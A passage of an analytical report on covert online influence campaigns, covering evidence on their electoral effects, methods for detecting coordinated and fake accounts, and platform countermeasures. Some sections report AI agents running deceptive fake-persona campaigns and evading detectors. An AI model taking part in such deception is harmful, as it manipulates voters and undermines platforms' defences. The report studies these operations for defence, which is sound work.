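Their survey took place a year after the election and left out people without a party, who may be easier to persuade, so it can't establish what effect the accounts had in 2016. A working paper discussed in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* did find that users changed the frequency and tone of their tweets after the agency's accounts contacted them, but its authors describe this as a correlation. The agency may have picked people who were already becoming more active.

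One way around this problem is to find something that changes how much the trolls post but is otherwise unconnected to American politics. Russian public holidays are a good choice because the agency's staff posted less on those days. Researchers can compare the candidates' betting odds after holidays with those after ordinary working days. But betting odds reflect what gamblers expect other people to do, so they are only indirect evidence of what voters think.

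### Bots around Brexit and the 2016 election

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social Media, Sentiment and Public Opinions*, give the best-known evidence for larger effects. They measured how much people tweeted in the hours after bots did, around the 2016 Brexit referendum and US election. Information spread through the network within about two hours, and people responded more to bots whose messages matched what they already believed.

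In a 2018 working paper, the same researchers estimated how many fewer tweets people would have posted in support of each side without the bots, then used the association between tweets and votes to convert the difference into vote shares. They calculated that bots could have added up to 1.76 percentage points to the Leave vote and 3.23 points to Trump's.

These would be very large effects. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so he would have lost the presidency with 3.23 points less. Leave won 51.9% of the vote and would still have had a bare majority with 1.76 points less.

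Both steps of the calculation are open to doubt. A televised debate can prompt bots and people to tweet at almost the same time, making it look as though the people are following the bots. And tweets may correlate with votes because people who have already chosen a candidate tweet in that candidate's favour, in which case more tweets would not produce more votes. According to the 2018 abstract, bots "could contribute to the vote outcomes". The published abstract of 2021 is more cautious, describing the results as consistent with the idea that bots affect how people tweet.

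This result doesn't directly contradict the study by Eady and colleagues, which looked at one Russian organisation rather than bots in general. But Eady and colleagues followed individuals and asked about their votes, which is much closer to measuring an effect on opinion than counting tweets is. The estimates of 1.76 and 3.23 points are better read as showing how large the effect could be under strong assumptions.

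### Experiments on real feeds

Other researchers have changed what people see on social media, which avoids comparing people who chose different feeds. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited about 35,000 users and paid a randomly chosen group to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the American vote. The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. Staying off Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

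People who left Facebook stopped seeing their friends' posts, political advertising and news there, as well as any covert propaganda. If losing all of this hardly changed their politics, the propaganda probably had little effect on the average user. The experiment is weaker evidence about unusual users or campaigns that last for years. Opposing influences on the platform may also have cancelled out, and people who left could still hear rumours from friends who stayed.

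A more recent experiment found that the content of a feed does affect how users feel about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Some saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. Within about ten days, their feelings shifted by roughly two points on a 100-point scale.

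The posts came from the users' ordinary feeds, not from a covert campaign. The researchers could directly change a noticeable share of what users saw, and an operator would need to do the same to have as much influence. The Russian accounts fell far short of that share, since users saw four posts a day from them and more than a hundred from the news media.

### What a survey can miss

Suppose a campaign reaches 100,000 of a country's 10 million voters and changes the votes of 1% of them. That is 1,000 votes, or 0.01% of the total. A random survey of 1,500 voters has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is 250 times as large. The survey would include about 15 people the campaign had reached, and would have an 86% chance of including nobody whose vote had changed. Shrinking the margin to 0.01 points would take a random sample of about 96 million people, more than nine times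 the number of voters in the country.

Researchers can improve their chances by comparing people who saw the material with people who didn't. If half of the 1,500 had seen it, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about five points, far too wide to detect a one-point effect. They would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking the same people before and after the campaign reduces the number needed, because researchers can subtract each person's starting opinion.

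The study by Eady and colleagues found no detectable effect. This is good evidence against the idea that Russian tweets turned large numbers of Clinton supporters into Trump supporters, but it can't rule out a few thousand changed votes across the country.

A few thousand votes rarely decide an election, but sometimes they do. In 2000, George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A campaign that moved 1,000 votes there from Bush to Al Gore would have reversed the result. Moving 1,000 votes spread over fifty states would almost certainly not have changed the outcome. An operator can target a closely divided state, but can't know beforehand that the margin will be that small, and a rival campaign may be moving votes the other way.

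### Romania annuls an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single figures. He had declared no campaign spending, and videos promoting him had spread widely on TikTok.

On 4 December the president published intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts becoming very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described one man paying $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. Two days later, just before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It had validated the first-round result earlier that week, after a recount.

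The Romanian court held that manipulation of voters and undeclared funding had undermined a free vote and given the candidates unequal chances. It did not estimate how many votes the TikTok accounts had changed, and it could find that the election had broken the rules without doing so. The ruling was about whether the election was fair, so people are wrong to cite it as proof that a covert TikTok campaign can win one.

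Other factors could explain much of Georgescu's vote. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties, he had real supporters, and the polls may have missed people who decided late. Responsibility for the online promotion is also less clear than the first accounts suggested. Romanian journalists at Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping him.

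In the election of May 2025, from which the authorities had barred Georgescu, another nationalist, George Simion, won about 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. So many votes for a similar candidate suggest that much of the demand for Georgescu's politics was real. But some people may have voted for Simion because the annulment had angered them, so the result doesn't settle how much the TikTok accounts contributed in 2024.

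A small shift in votes might be enough to alter an election. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, Elena Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, to second place and a spot in the run-off by 2,740 votes out of about 9.2 million. If 1,371 of her voters had chosen him instead, he would have gone through. No survey could have detected a change that small, and nobody can say whether any of the online campaigns caused one.

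### Sceptics and pessimists

Researchers disagree about how much online manipulation matters, partly because they are not always addressing the same question. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about generative AI were overblown. They pointed out that false material was already plentiful and that only a small group wanted much of it, so producing more would not attract more readers. They also doubted that better writing or personalised messages would make much difference.

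Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed studies of what people see online. They concluded that most people encounter little false or inflammatory content, and that a small fringe who already want such content see most of it. They thought platforms should pay more attention to that fringe, and researchers should do more work outside the United States and Europe.

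*Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite view. A central example is the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American election, which helped to bring about the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The example shows that a lie can do serious damage even if most people reject it. However, Trump spread that claim under his own name to an enormous audience, so it is weak evidence that networks of fake accounts can create false beliefs.

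Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about AI swarms in *Science*, accept that researchers found no effect of the Russian Twitter campaign on opinions or turnout. But they argue that the agency behind it also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, and that its human staff could produce and test only a limited amount of content. In their view, AI removes these limits, so the failures of 2016 are weak evidence of what a swarm could do.

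The sceptics better explain the evidence on campaigns' audiences. Simon and his co-authors wrote before AI agents could run accounts, and operators have since gained cheaper writing, more languages and, at least in laboratories, more persuasive arguments. Yet most of the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed in 2026 still found few real readers, as one would expect if campaigns mainly lacked attention rather than material. Exposure to Russian tweets was also concentrated among committed Republicans, which fits the sceptics' account.

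They have more difficulty explaining the Iranian bylines, because AI should not have helped an operator get past editors if writing quality hardly mattered. They also have difficulty with harms that don't depend on persuading an average reader, such as a journalist's withdrawal after months of abuse, or Iranians telling someone who posed as a friend what they thought of their government. Ecker, Schroeder and their colleagues can account for such cases more easily because they consider damage to particular people and institutions as well as shifts in average opinion.

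Schroeder and colleagues' argument about AI would gain support if automated campaigns began to attract large real audiences without help from a broadcaster or newspaper. The Iranian agents that posed as Americans gained tens of thousands of followers, though some may have been fake and nobody has measured the agents' effect. By contrast, the operation that OpenAI rated highest relied on a forged email and a politician's reaction.

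The best studies of whether campaigns change opinion also come from a narrow range of places. Eady's and Bail's teams both studied Americans on Twitter, in a country with many competing news outlets and two parties whose supporters seldom change sides. Listeners in Bangui who hear Russian material on a local radio station have fewer ways to check it and may have no strong opinion of the French politicians it attacks. The operation there reached them every day through a trusted local voice, and no one has published a survey of what they believe.

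## Finding coordinated and fake accounts

The sixth premise is that defenders can find and counter campaigns without silencing genuine speakers. Finding a campaign can mean identifying accounts that act together, identifying accounts run by software, or working out who is behind them. An investigator can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. She might show that fifty accounts coordinate their posts without learning who controls them, or correctly identify a bot that only publishes weather reports and isn't part of a campaign.

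### How researchers measure coordination

Many detectors examine one account at a time, so they miss campaigns whose members all look ordinary. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) give the example of usernames. One account that changes its name is unremarkable, but accounts that take turns using the same names are probably coordinated. Their method, which many later studies have adapted, assumes that real users act fairly independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. With other researchers' refinements, the method has seven steps.

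1. Choose a behaviour that would be suspicious if many accounts had it in common, such as posting the same links or reposting the same messages.
2. List each account's actions of that kind, and drop accounts with too few to compare.
3. Draw a network that joins each account to every item it shared.
4. Give popular items less weight, because two people who both share the day's biggest story have revealed little about themselves.
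5. Turn this into a network of accounts alone, in which the strength of each tie is the similarity between two accounts' lists.
6. Work out how similar the two lists would probably be by chance.
7. Keep only the strongest or most surprising ties, and pick out the clusters of accounts that they still join.

The usual measure in the fifth step is cosine similarity. Each account is written as a row of numbers, with a 1 for every link it shared and a 0 for every link it didn't. If two accounts each shared four links and had three in common, multiplying their rows item by item and adding the results gives 3. Each row has a length of 2, the square root of the sum of its four 1s. The similarity is 3 divided by the product of the two lengths, 2 × 2, or 0.75. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

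Whether a score of 0.75 is suspicious depends on how many links were circulating. If two people each pick four links at random from 1,000, the chance that they have at least three in common is about one in ten million. But if only five links are circulating, as might happen the morning after an election, any two people who each share four must have at least three in common, because each leaves out only one. Every such pair scores 0.75 or 1, even if nobody has coordinated.

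Giving popular items less weight solves part of this problem. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) weight each item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 500 of them shared has a weight of 1.1, and a link that only 10 shared has a weight of 4.6. If the three links that two accounts have in common are viral and each account's fourth link is rare, their similarity falls from 0.75 to 0.15. If the three are rare and the fourth links are viral, it rises to 0.98. On the morning after the election, however, all five links are equally popular, so the weights cancel out and the innocent pairs still score 0.75.

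The sixth step is meant to catch such cases. In principle, the analyst shuffles the record of who shared what, keeping each account's total activity and each item's popularity the same, and then measures the similarity again. Silva and colleagues approximate this with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. In data from a Cuban operation, they found two pairs of accounts whose hashtags had a similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random draws were that similar for the less active pair, compared with more than 90% for the busier pair. Two accounts that had each used 500 hashtags would typically have a similarity above 0.9 by chance alone, compared with about 0.2 if each had used ten.

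A result that chance would produce only 1% of the time is weak evidence when many pairs of accounts are tested. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, so up to about 5,000 pairs could pass that test by chance. Silva and colleagues don't correct for this, and they use their scores to rank accounts by suspicion instead of treating each score as a formal test.

There is no agreed cut-off for the seventh step. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of ties in several of their case studies. This kind of rule always keeps some ties, even in data that contains no campaign, which is one reason they recommend that someone read the posts in each cluster. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the 2024 American election, set its cut-offs by looking for dense clusters, on the assumption that coordinated accounts form them. It left more quantitative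 methods of setting cut-offs to later work. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) used much the same method and found, among other things, a cluster of accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags.

Timing also helps, since two accounts that post the same link ten seconds apart are more suspicious than two that post it a week apart. Many studies count only matches within a fixed window, which may suit one campaign but not another. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) gives a match less weight as the gap grows. Its method builds on a formula for scientific co-authorship, in which a paper by two people adds 1 to the strength of their tie, while a paper by 101 people adds only a hundredth to the tie between each pair.

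These methods work much better on some operations than on others. Silva and colleagues combined evidence from reposts, hashtags and links, and tested the method on nine operations that platforms had attributed to six states. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and their best version averaged 75%. It got almost every comparison right for a Venezuelan operation but only 34% for an Iranian one. These figures cover only accounts with enough activity to compare, which in one Chinese operation was 124 of 699 accounts.

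### Coordination without deception

On one day before the 2018 American midterm elections, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at the president whenever somebody died from gun violence. If each account belonged to a real person who had chosen to use the app, the cluster was more like the trade union's letter drive than the hundred fake citizens. The researchers note that some of the tweets didn't match an independent record of gun deaths, but that has no bearing on whether the people were real. One of the smallest clusters that day was two accounts that had shared an animal welfare group's list of endorsed candidates.

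Pacheco and colleagues say their method does not identify the intent behind coordination or whether the accounts are authentic. It can also find coordination where there is none, because a newspaper's "share" button may give thousands of strangers the same wording. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (2025) reports that techniques of this kind found deceptive influence operations on Facebook, but that most of what they found was other activity, such as media groups sharing their own news stories, activists sharing memes, and networks advertising gambling. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, which examines three online operations in detail, describes a persistent difficulty in telling an orchestrated campaign from the spontaneous behaviour of a crowd.

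Comparing suspected accounts with ordinary users can expose some of these mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported that thirteen states had deliberately coordinated their operations on Twitter. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, re-examined this claim using a comparison group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. For example, the apparent special relationship between accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and accounts run from Qatar was not unusual compared with the ordinary users. Without any coordination, a difference at least as large would have appeared 49% of the time for reposts and 44% for replies.

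None of the pairs of states that Pantè and colleagues tested passed. This doesn't prove that the thirteen states acted separately, because the researchers had no comparison data for some operations and governments may cooperate in ways that leave no trace in their posts. But it removes the reason for thinking they acted together. Anyone who reports a coordinated network without a comparison group may be making the same mistake.

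### Who is behind a network

Investigators need evidence about the accounts themselves to show that one operator is posing as a hundred citizens, and platforms hold most of it. A platform can see which devices and internet addresses accounts log in from, which phone numbers and email addresses they registered with, and who paid for their advertisements. If eighty supposed residents of a town all log in from the same three phones in another country, their agreement about a new bypass is not independent, even if their posts look different. A shared internet address alone is much weaker evidence, because a family, a library or an office may use a single connection.

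Outsiders have to work with public information. They can sometimes show that several websites share a server, a registration record or an owner, although a shared server is weak evidence because a cheap hosting company may keep thousands of unrelated sites on one machine. They can also study working hours and email domains, as the Citizen Lab did with PRISONBREAK, a network of accounts posing as Iranians. Leaked documents are rarer but can prove more. The leaked emails from Zhanggong showed which office had ordered the posts, something similarity scores could not have shown.

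Pamment and Smith (2022) sort the evidence of who is behind an operation into four types in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a report for two research centres linked to NATO and the EU. Technical evidence is the digital traces that operators leave. Behavioural evidence is the methods they are known for. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political situation and the likely motive. The fourth type is a legal and ethical judgement about whether it is right to name somebody. Governments may add classified intelligence, but they usually publish only their conclusion.

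Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that only 19 made their own attribution. Another 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to an outside attribution, and four made none. Twitter had supplied data for 66% of the reports and Facebook for 59%, but the platforms did not share the underlying technical data. They often told a few trusted research groups about a network in advance, and those groups then tried to confirm the platform's conclusion from public material but did not always succeed. Several reports that name the same culprit may therefore all depend on a single company's attribution. Access has since worsened in some respects. Silva and colleagues complain that most platforms are so closed that data on past or present operations is extremely hard to get.

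Investigators may identify the people who run a network without learning who the client is. Meta did not name the clients behind the Israeli network that commented on its own posts. In another case, Meta connected Moscow's ANO Dialog to the long-running Russian campaign Doppelganger because both had given work to the same contractor and used similar web redirects. Either clue alone would be weak evidence, since a contractor can have unrelated customers and anyone can copy a redirect. They are more persuasive together, particularly because the US Justice Department had already tied ANO Dialog to Doppelganger's early infrastructure.

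Platforms may also hesitate to blame a government that could restrict their access to a market or retaliate with new regulation, according to Pamment and Smith. When they do name someone, they may use a phrase such as "individuals associated with" a ministry, which does not make clear whether the minister ordered the operation.

Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, observe that researchers have paid little attention to identifying who commissions campaigns, and propose a model for doing so. According to the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, the model uses a campaign's scale, how elaborate it is and how well it is disguised as clues to who could afford it. Miriam Milzner adds that the effort put into hiding a campaign reveals how much the client stands to lose from exposure. This approach is sensible, but AI may be making it harder to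 infer a client's wealth, because a small firm can now produce a campaign with a thousand distinct characters and fluent posts in ten languages, which once implied a large payroll.

### Bot detectors and rare targets

A bot detector only estimates whether software runs an account, so used alone it will miss many campaigns. Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores in three of their case studies, and in two, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores.

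Researchers usually build a detector by training a program on thousands of accounts they have labelled as human or automated, so that it learns which features distinguish the two. In the data behind *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), bot accounts were on average about two years newer than human accounts, had fewer followers and more often kept the default profile. People who have just joined, for example to follow a relative, can also fit this description.

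Most detectors produce a score, and whoever uses them must choose the cut-off above which an account counts as a bot. The best known, Indiana University's Botometer, uses more than 1,000 features. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who spread false news, notes that researchers using a version scored from 0 to 1 have set the cut-off anywhere from 0.25 to 0.76. It found 11 suspected bots in its own sample but kept them because the tool is known to flag real people. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used scores from 1 to 5, for which earlier cut-offs ran from 2.5 to 4. It averaged its results over that range and concluded that bots made up 48.5% of the accounts promoting false claims about cancer. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of cut-off but doesn't show which one is right.

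Even if a detector is accurate, many of its flags will be wrong when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of the fake accounts and 95% of the real ones. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 real ones. Only 16% of the flags are correct, so suspending every flagged account would remove about five real accounts for every fake one.

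Errors on real accounts matter most because real accounts far outnumber fake ones. If the detector were right about 99.9% of real accounts and still caught 95% of the fakes, it would flag only 990 real people, and about 91% of its flags would be correct.

Published detectors often fall between these two. The one in *FISSION* (2026) correctly classified 98.66% of the humans and 99.56% of the bots in an old collection of Twitter accounts. On the imaginary platform, it would flag 9,956 fakes and 13,266 real people, so 43% of its flags would be correct. On Wikipedia, it correctly classified about 95% of both sockpuppets (extra accounts that somebody runs under other names) and genuine accounts. With that accuracy, 18% of its flags on the imaginary platform would be correct. The Twitter accounts that it misclassified in every trial tended to have little history. Of these 20 accounts, 60% had fewer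 than 20 recorded actions, compared with 23% of the whole collection.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fake accounts are among those checked. If half the accounts on an investigator's list are fake, the 95% detector will be right about 95% of those it flags. A second source of evidence can also raise the share. On the original platform, the odds that an account is fake are 1 to 99. One flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a second flag from an equally good but independent detector multiplies them by 19 again. The odds are then 361 to 99, which makes the account 78% likely to be fake. Login records might provide independent evidence, but a second detector that learned from the same examples probably wouldn't, because it would tend to misjudge the same accounts.

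Detectors may also be less accurate than reported. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), standard tests often exaggerate performance because researchers pick the human accounts at random. A typical user posts rarely and is easy to tell from a busy bot. A fairer test would compare bots with people who post as often as they do, including campaigners in election week. Suspending these people by mistake would also be especially harmful in a democracy.

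### What language models change

Detectors can recognise many accounts that language models run, at least in the collections that researchers use for testing. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile details, patterns of posting and replying, and the results of two programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. It classified 98.46% of accounts correctly in one collection and 97.50% in another. The first collection is from 2023 but takes its human accounts from older collections, some from 2017 to 2019, so differences between the periods may explain part of the detector's success. The second comes from a simulation. Neither contains bots that run on 2026 models, and Wang and colleagues report that detectors designed for older bots are less accurate on AI-run ones.

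A bigger weakness is that detectors don't transfer well from one operator to another. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured this on archived Twitter campaigns with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of campaign accounts found and has a maximum of 1. Detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 on campaigns from the state they were trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on those from a different state. Tian and Rizoiu's new training method, published in November, raised the score on unfamiliar states to 0.81. The archived campaigns are several years old, however, so it is unclear whether the method does as well on operations that AI agents run today.

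Researchers seldom know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign, so they mostly test detectors on networks that platforms have already caught. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding AI-written campaigns about invented organisations and rumours to a copy of real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, without publishing the campaigns on Telegram. Detectors that look for obvious overlap between posts had worked on older campaigns but often failed on these. A method that compares the meaning of posts did much better. It reliably found loud campaigns, even when they used two languages, but it couldn't pick out quiet ones.

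The false alarms are relevant to the sixth premise. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis made the detector sensitive enough to catch most of a quiet campaign, it also flagged genuine channels, and far more of them from some political camps than from others. News aggregators and outlets close to a government were the most likely to be wrongly flagged, because they repeat the same sources and so resemble one another. Some of the groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a platform that relied on such a detector could unintentionally penalise one side of an argument more than the other.

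All the detectors failed in a second test, where AI agents imitated the ordinary channels as well. The agents' posts were so similar that even the ordinary channels looked like a campaign. Real Telegram channels are much more varied, so this is mainly a problem for simulations. It might also affect real platforms if enough genuine users let the same few models write their posts.

Meta is more optimistic. It found the AI-assisted networks in its August 2026 report through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts. It concluded that behavioural detection methods "remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations" because operators can't entirely hide such signals. An experiment described earlier gives this some support. When Orlando and colleagues told simulated campaign agents who their teammates were, the agents formed denser networks, wrote more similar messages and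 reposted more of the same material. Detection tools could look for these patterns, but the experiment didn't test whether they could distinguish the agents from real users.

Meta's judgement doesn't contradict the poor results from Telegram, because Meta has much more information. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used only public messages, as outside researchers generally must. Meta could find the stockpiled accounts in Pakistan, for example, even though most were dormant and comparing their posts would have revealed little. Platforms can also use language models for detection. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that large models are often too slow and expensive to check every post, so platforms tend to use them for difficult cases that smaller programs can't resolve.

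But Meta based its judgement on the networks it had caught, so undetected networks couldn't count against it. If its methods caught twelve networks this year, those twelve would be evidence that the methods work, whether Meta had missed three others or three hundred. Academic research has a similar limitation. *Just the tip of the iceberg?* (Milzner, Thiele and Gong, 2025) reviewed 83 studies of manipulation campaigns, all of them campaigns that somebody had observed. Meta itself expects that defenders' current advantage over AI-assisted operators probably won't last indefinitely.

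A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake could give a rough estimate of how many networks platforms miss. Suppose two teams search a platform separately. One finds 20 networks, the other finds 15, and 10 networks are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's networks, so it has probably found about half of all networks, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain hidden. The estimate is too low if some networks are hard for both teams to find, and those may well be the most skilful ones. A platform could avoid that problem by doing what Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, adding test campaigns to a private copy of its data and publishing the share that its detectors caught, along with the number of real users they flagged by mistake.

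## What platforms and AI companies do about it

A platform that finds a network of fake accounts can delete the accounts, give their likes less weight, slow their activity, label them or stop paying them. Each of these measures sometimes affects genuine users by mistake, but some mistakes are easier to reverse than others.

### Removing networks

Meta deletes all of a network's accounts and pages at once to make it harder for the operators to return. The company has reported networks run from 81 countries, including 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China.

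An operator can replace a new account cheaply but loses more when a platform removes one with many followers. If advertising attracted all 184,200 followers of the pro-Russian network based in France and Spain, each follower cost about 12 cents, and the operators lost that investment when Meta deleted the pages. Some operators prepare for removal. According to Meta, an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept reserve accounts. A Russian network aimed at Hungary created some of its pages months ahead, posted real news on them, then renamed them all just before its campaign.

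Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for imitating Western news sites, has kept returning since Meta first reported on it in 2022. By late 2024 it was running large numbers of crude advertisements on Meta's platforms, each an image with a little text and no link, aimed mainly at Germany, France and Israel. It was no longer trying to build an audience there and had few followers to lose, so each removal did little to set it back.

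In late January 2026 the advertisements suddenly stopped for more than a month, for which Meta gives no reason. They resumed in March with the same methods but a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. They claimed that the opposition Tisza party would harm the country through shadowy deals with Brussels. Meta says it detected and removed this material before the vote. In late May the campaign returned to France and Germany but dropped Israel.

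The organisations behind Doppelganger also started smaller campaigns that tried harder to look genuine, including ANO Dialog's networks aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. The Social Design Agency ran 21 accounts and pages, with about 1,300 followers, that promoted sham news outlets to Ukrainians and other Europeans.

Meta argues that constant pressure forces the operators to keep changing and makes their work worse. The crude advertisements fit that explanation, but a contractor paid for volume might produce them anyway. Meta also accepts that disruption "rarely eliminates" a threat and tends to move it elsewhere.

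Meta says its systems typically block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. In *Influence by Design* (2025), the research groups CheckFirst, Reset Tech and AI Forensics used leaked files to show that Meta accepted more than 8,000 advertisements, worth about $338,000, from the Social Design Agency in 2023 and 2024. Outsiders would need Meta's records to confirm how much its blocking has improved since then.

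Removing a whole network can also silence people who joined it in good faith. In July 2018 Facebook deleted a group of fake pages. One of them had created an event page for a protest against a white supremacist rally in Washington, and real activists were co-hosting the event and using the event page to organise. Facebook took that page down as well.

Operators can also get platforms to act against genuine critics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who reported on a campaign against the dissident Hui Bo. By this user's account, operators insulted Hui on X until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints had any effect, but in November 2025 X was restricting Hui's account, and a search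 for his name returned impostor accounts instead.

### Discounting, slowing and not paying

A platform that suspects an account is fake but isn't sure can give its views and likes less weight. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 real people liked a post, 200 fake accounts then viewed and liked it, and the platform promoted any post with a like rate above 5%. If the platform weights each account by its estimated chance of being real, and the estimates average 90% for the real accounts and 10% for the fakes, the post has 38 weighted likes from 920 weighted views. That is a rate of 4.1%, too low to be promoted. Deleting three-quarters of the fakes and counting the rest in full left the rate at 6.7%.

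Mistakes do less harm than wrongful suspensions would, because a newcomer the software wrongly rates at 10% can still post. But she may never find out that her likes barely count, so she can't appeal.

Platforms publish little about how well such discounting works. In 2019 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, tested whether platforms remove fake engagement. It paid €300 for about 54,000 fake likes, comments, views and followers on several platforms, and about four-fifths were still there four weeks later. Platforms have changed much since then, but outsiders can repeat this kind of test cheaply and without a company's permission.

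Limits on posting speed are simpler because they apply to every account, so the platform doesn't have to decide which ones are fake. In the example of the flooded protest hashtag, 100 fake accounts could produce the 1,900 posts an hour by posting 19 times each. A limit of two posts an hour would cut their output to 200, and the residents would get about 17 of the 50 places on the search page instead of 2.5. But the operator could restore the flood with 850 more accounts, which would cost $68 at eight cents each.

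Many campaigns post too slowly to reach a platform's daily posting limit. OpenAI found instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day in a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. X's long-standing limit was 2,400 posts a day. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop a resident posting updates from a demolition every few minutes.

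Limits on forwarding have better evidence behind them. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company reported that the number of such messages sent fell by 70%. The limit slowed useful messages as well as rumours.

Many platforms share advertising income with popular accounts, so they can also refuse to pay for fake engagement. In July 2025 Meta said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of that year, in some cases by stopping them from earning money. This may deter people who run pages such as "Indiana Life" for the income, but not a foreign ministry, which doesn't post to earn advertising money. People who make a living from their posts have the most to lose if a platform penalizes them by mistake.

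### Labels and notes

Labels leave a post up and give readers more information about it. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross found in a 2020 experiment that labelling videos from the Russian broadcaster RT as state-funded could counteract their effect on viewers, but only if the label was prominent.

Twitter labelled state media from 2020 until April 2023. Shortly before dropping the labels, it called NPR "state-affiliated", the term it used for Russian and Chinese propaganda outlets, although NPR gets very little government money and is editorially independent. NPR stopped posting there. NewsGuard found that engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media on Twitter rose by 70% in the 90 days after Twitter removed the labels. Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely it recommended these outlets, so removing the labels may explain only part of the rise. Labelling openly state-run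 media also doesn't help users identify outlets that hide their owners.

Platforms can expose some hidden operators by showing where an account is run from. The Rudnev campaign created six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. One gave an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook listed its managers as being in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI also found a page called "Kenya Watchtower" in a Russian campaign, and its public history showed that it had once been named "Farmtown5".

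In November 2025, X began showing the country where each account is based, and it soon acknowledged that some locations were wrong. Users can choose to show a wider region instead, which matters to people in countries that jail critics. Skilled operators can mislead the system by disguising where they connect from. The Iranians who posed as ordinary Americans on Instagram, for example, connected only through American and Canadian internet addresses.

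In X's Community Notes, readers write corrections and vote on whether they are helpful. X's software estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters' political leanings, and shows the note only if enough support remains after subtracting that part. Suppose 900 people from one camp and 100 from the other vote on a note, and 90% of the first camp but only 10% of the second find it helpful. The simple average is 82%, but giving the camps equal weight, as the software roughly does, produces 50%. A note that 70% of each camp finds helpful would rank higher. An influence operation therefore gains little by adding votes on one side, but AI agents that had spent months voting like members of both camps could be harder to stop.

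Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that posts received 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. Over the posts' whole lifetime the reduction was only 12%, because most reposts came before the note. Most proposed notes never appear, often because too few people from both camps rate them. Notes do little harm to genuine speakers, since the post stays up and anyone can dispute the correction. Like other counter-speech, they are a poor defence against fake crowds unless they reveal who runs them.

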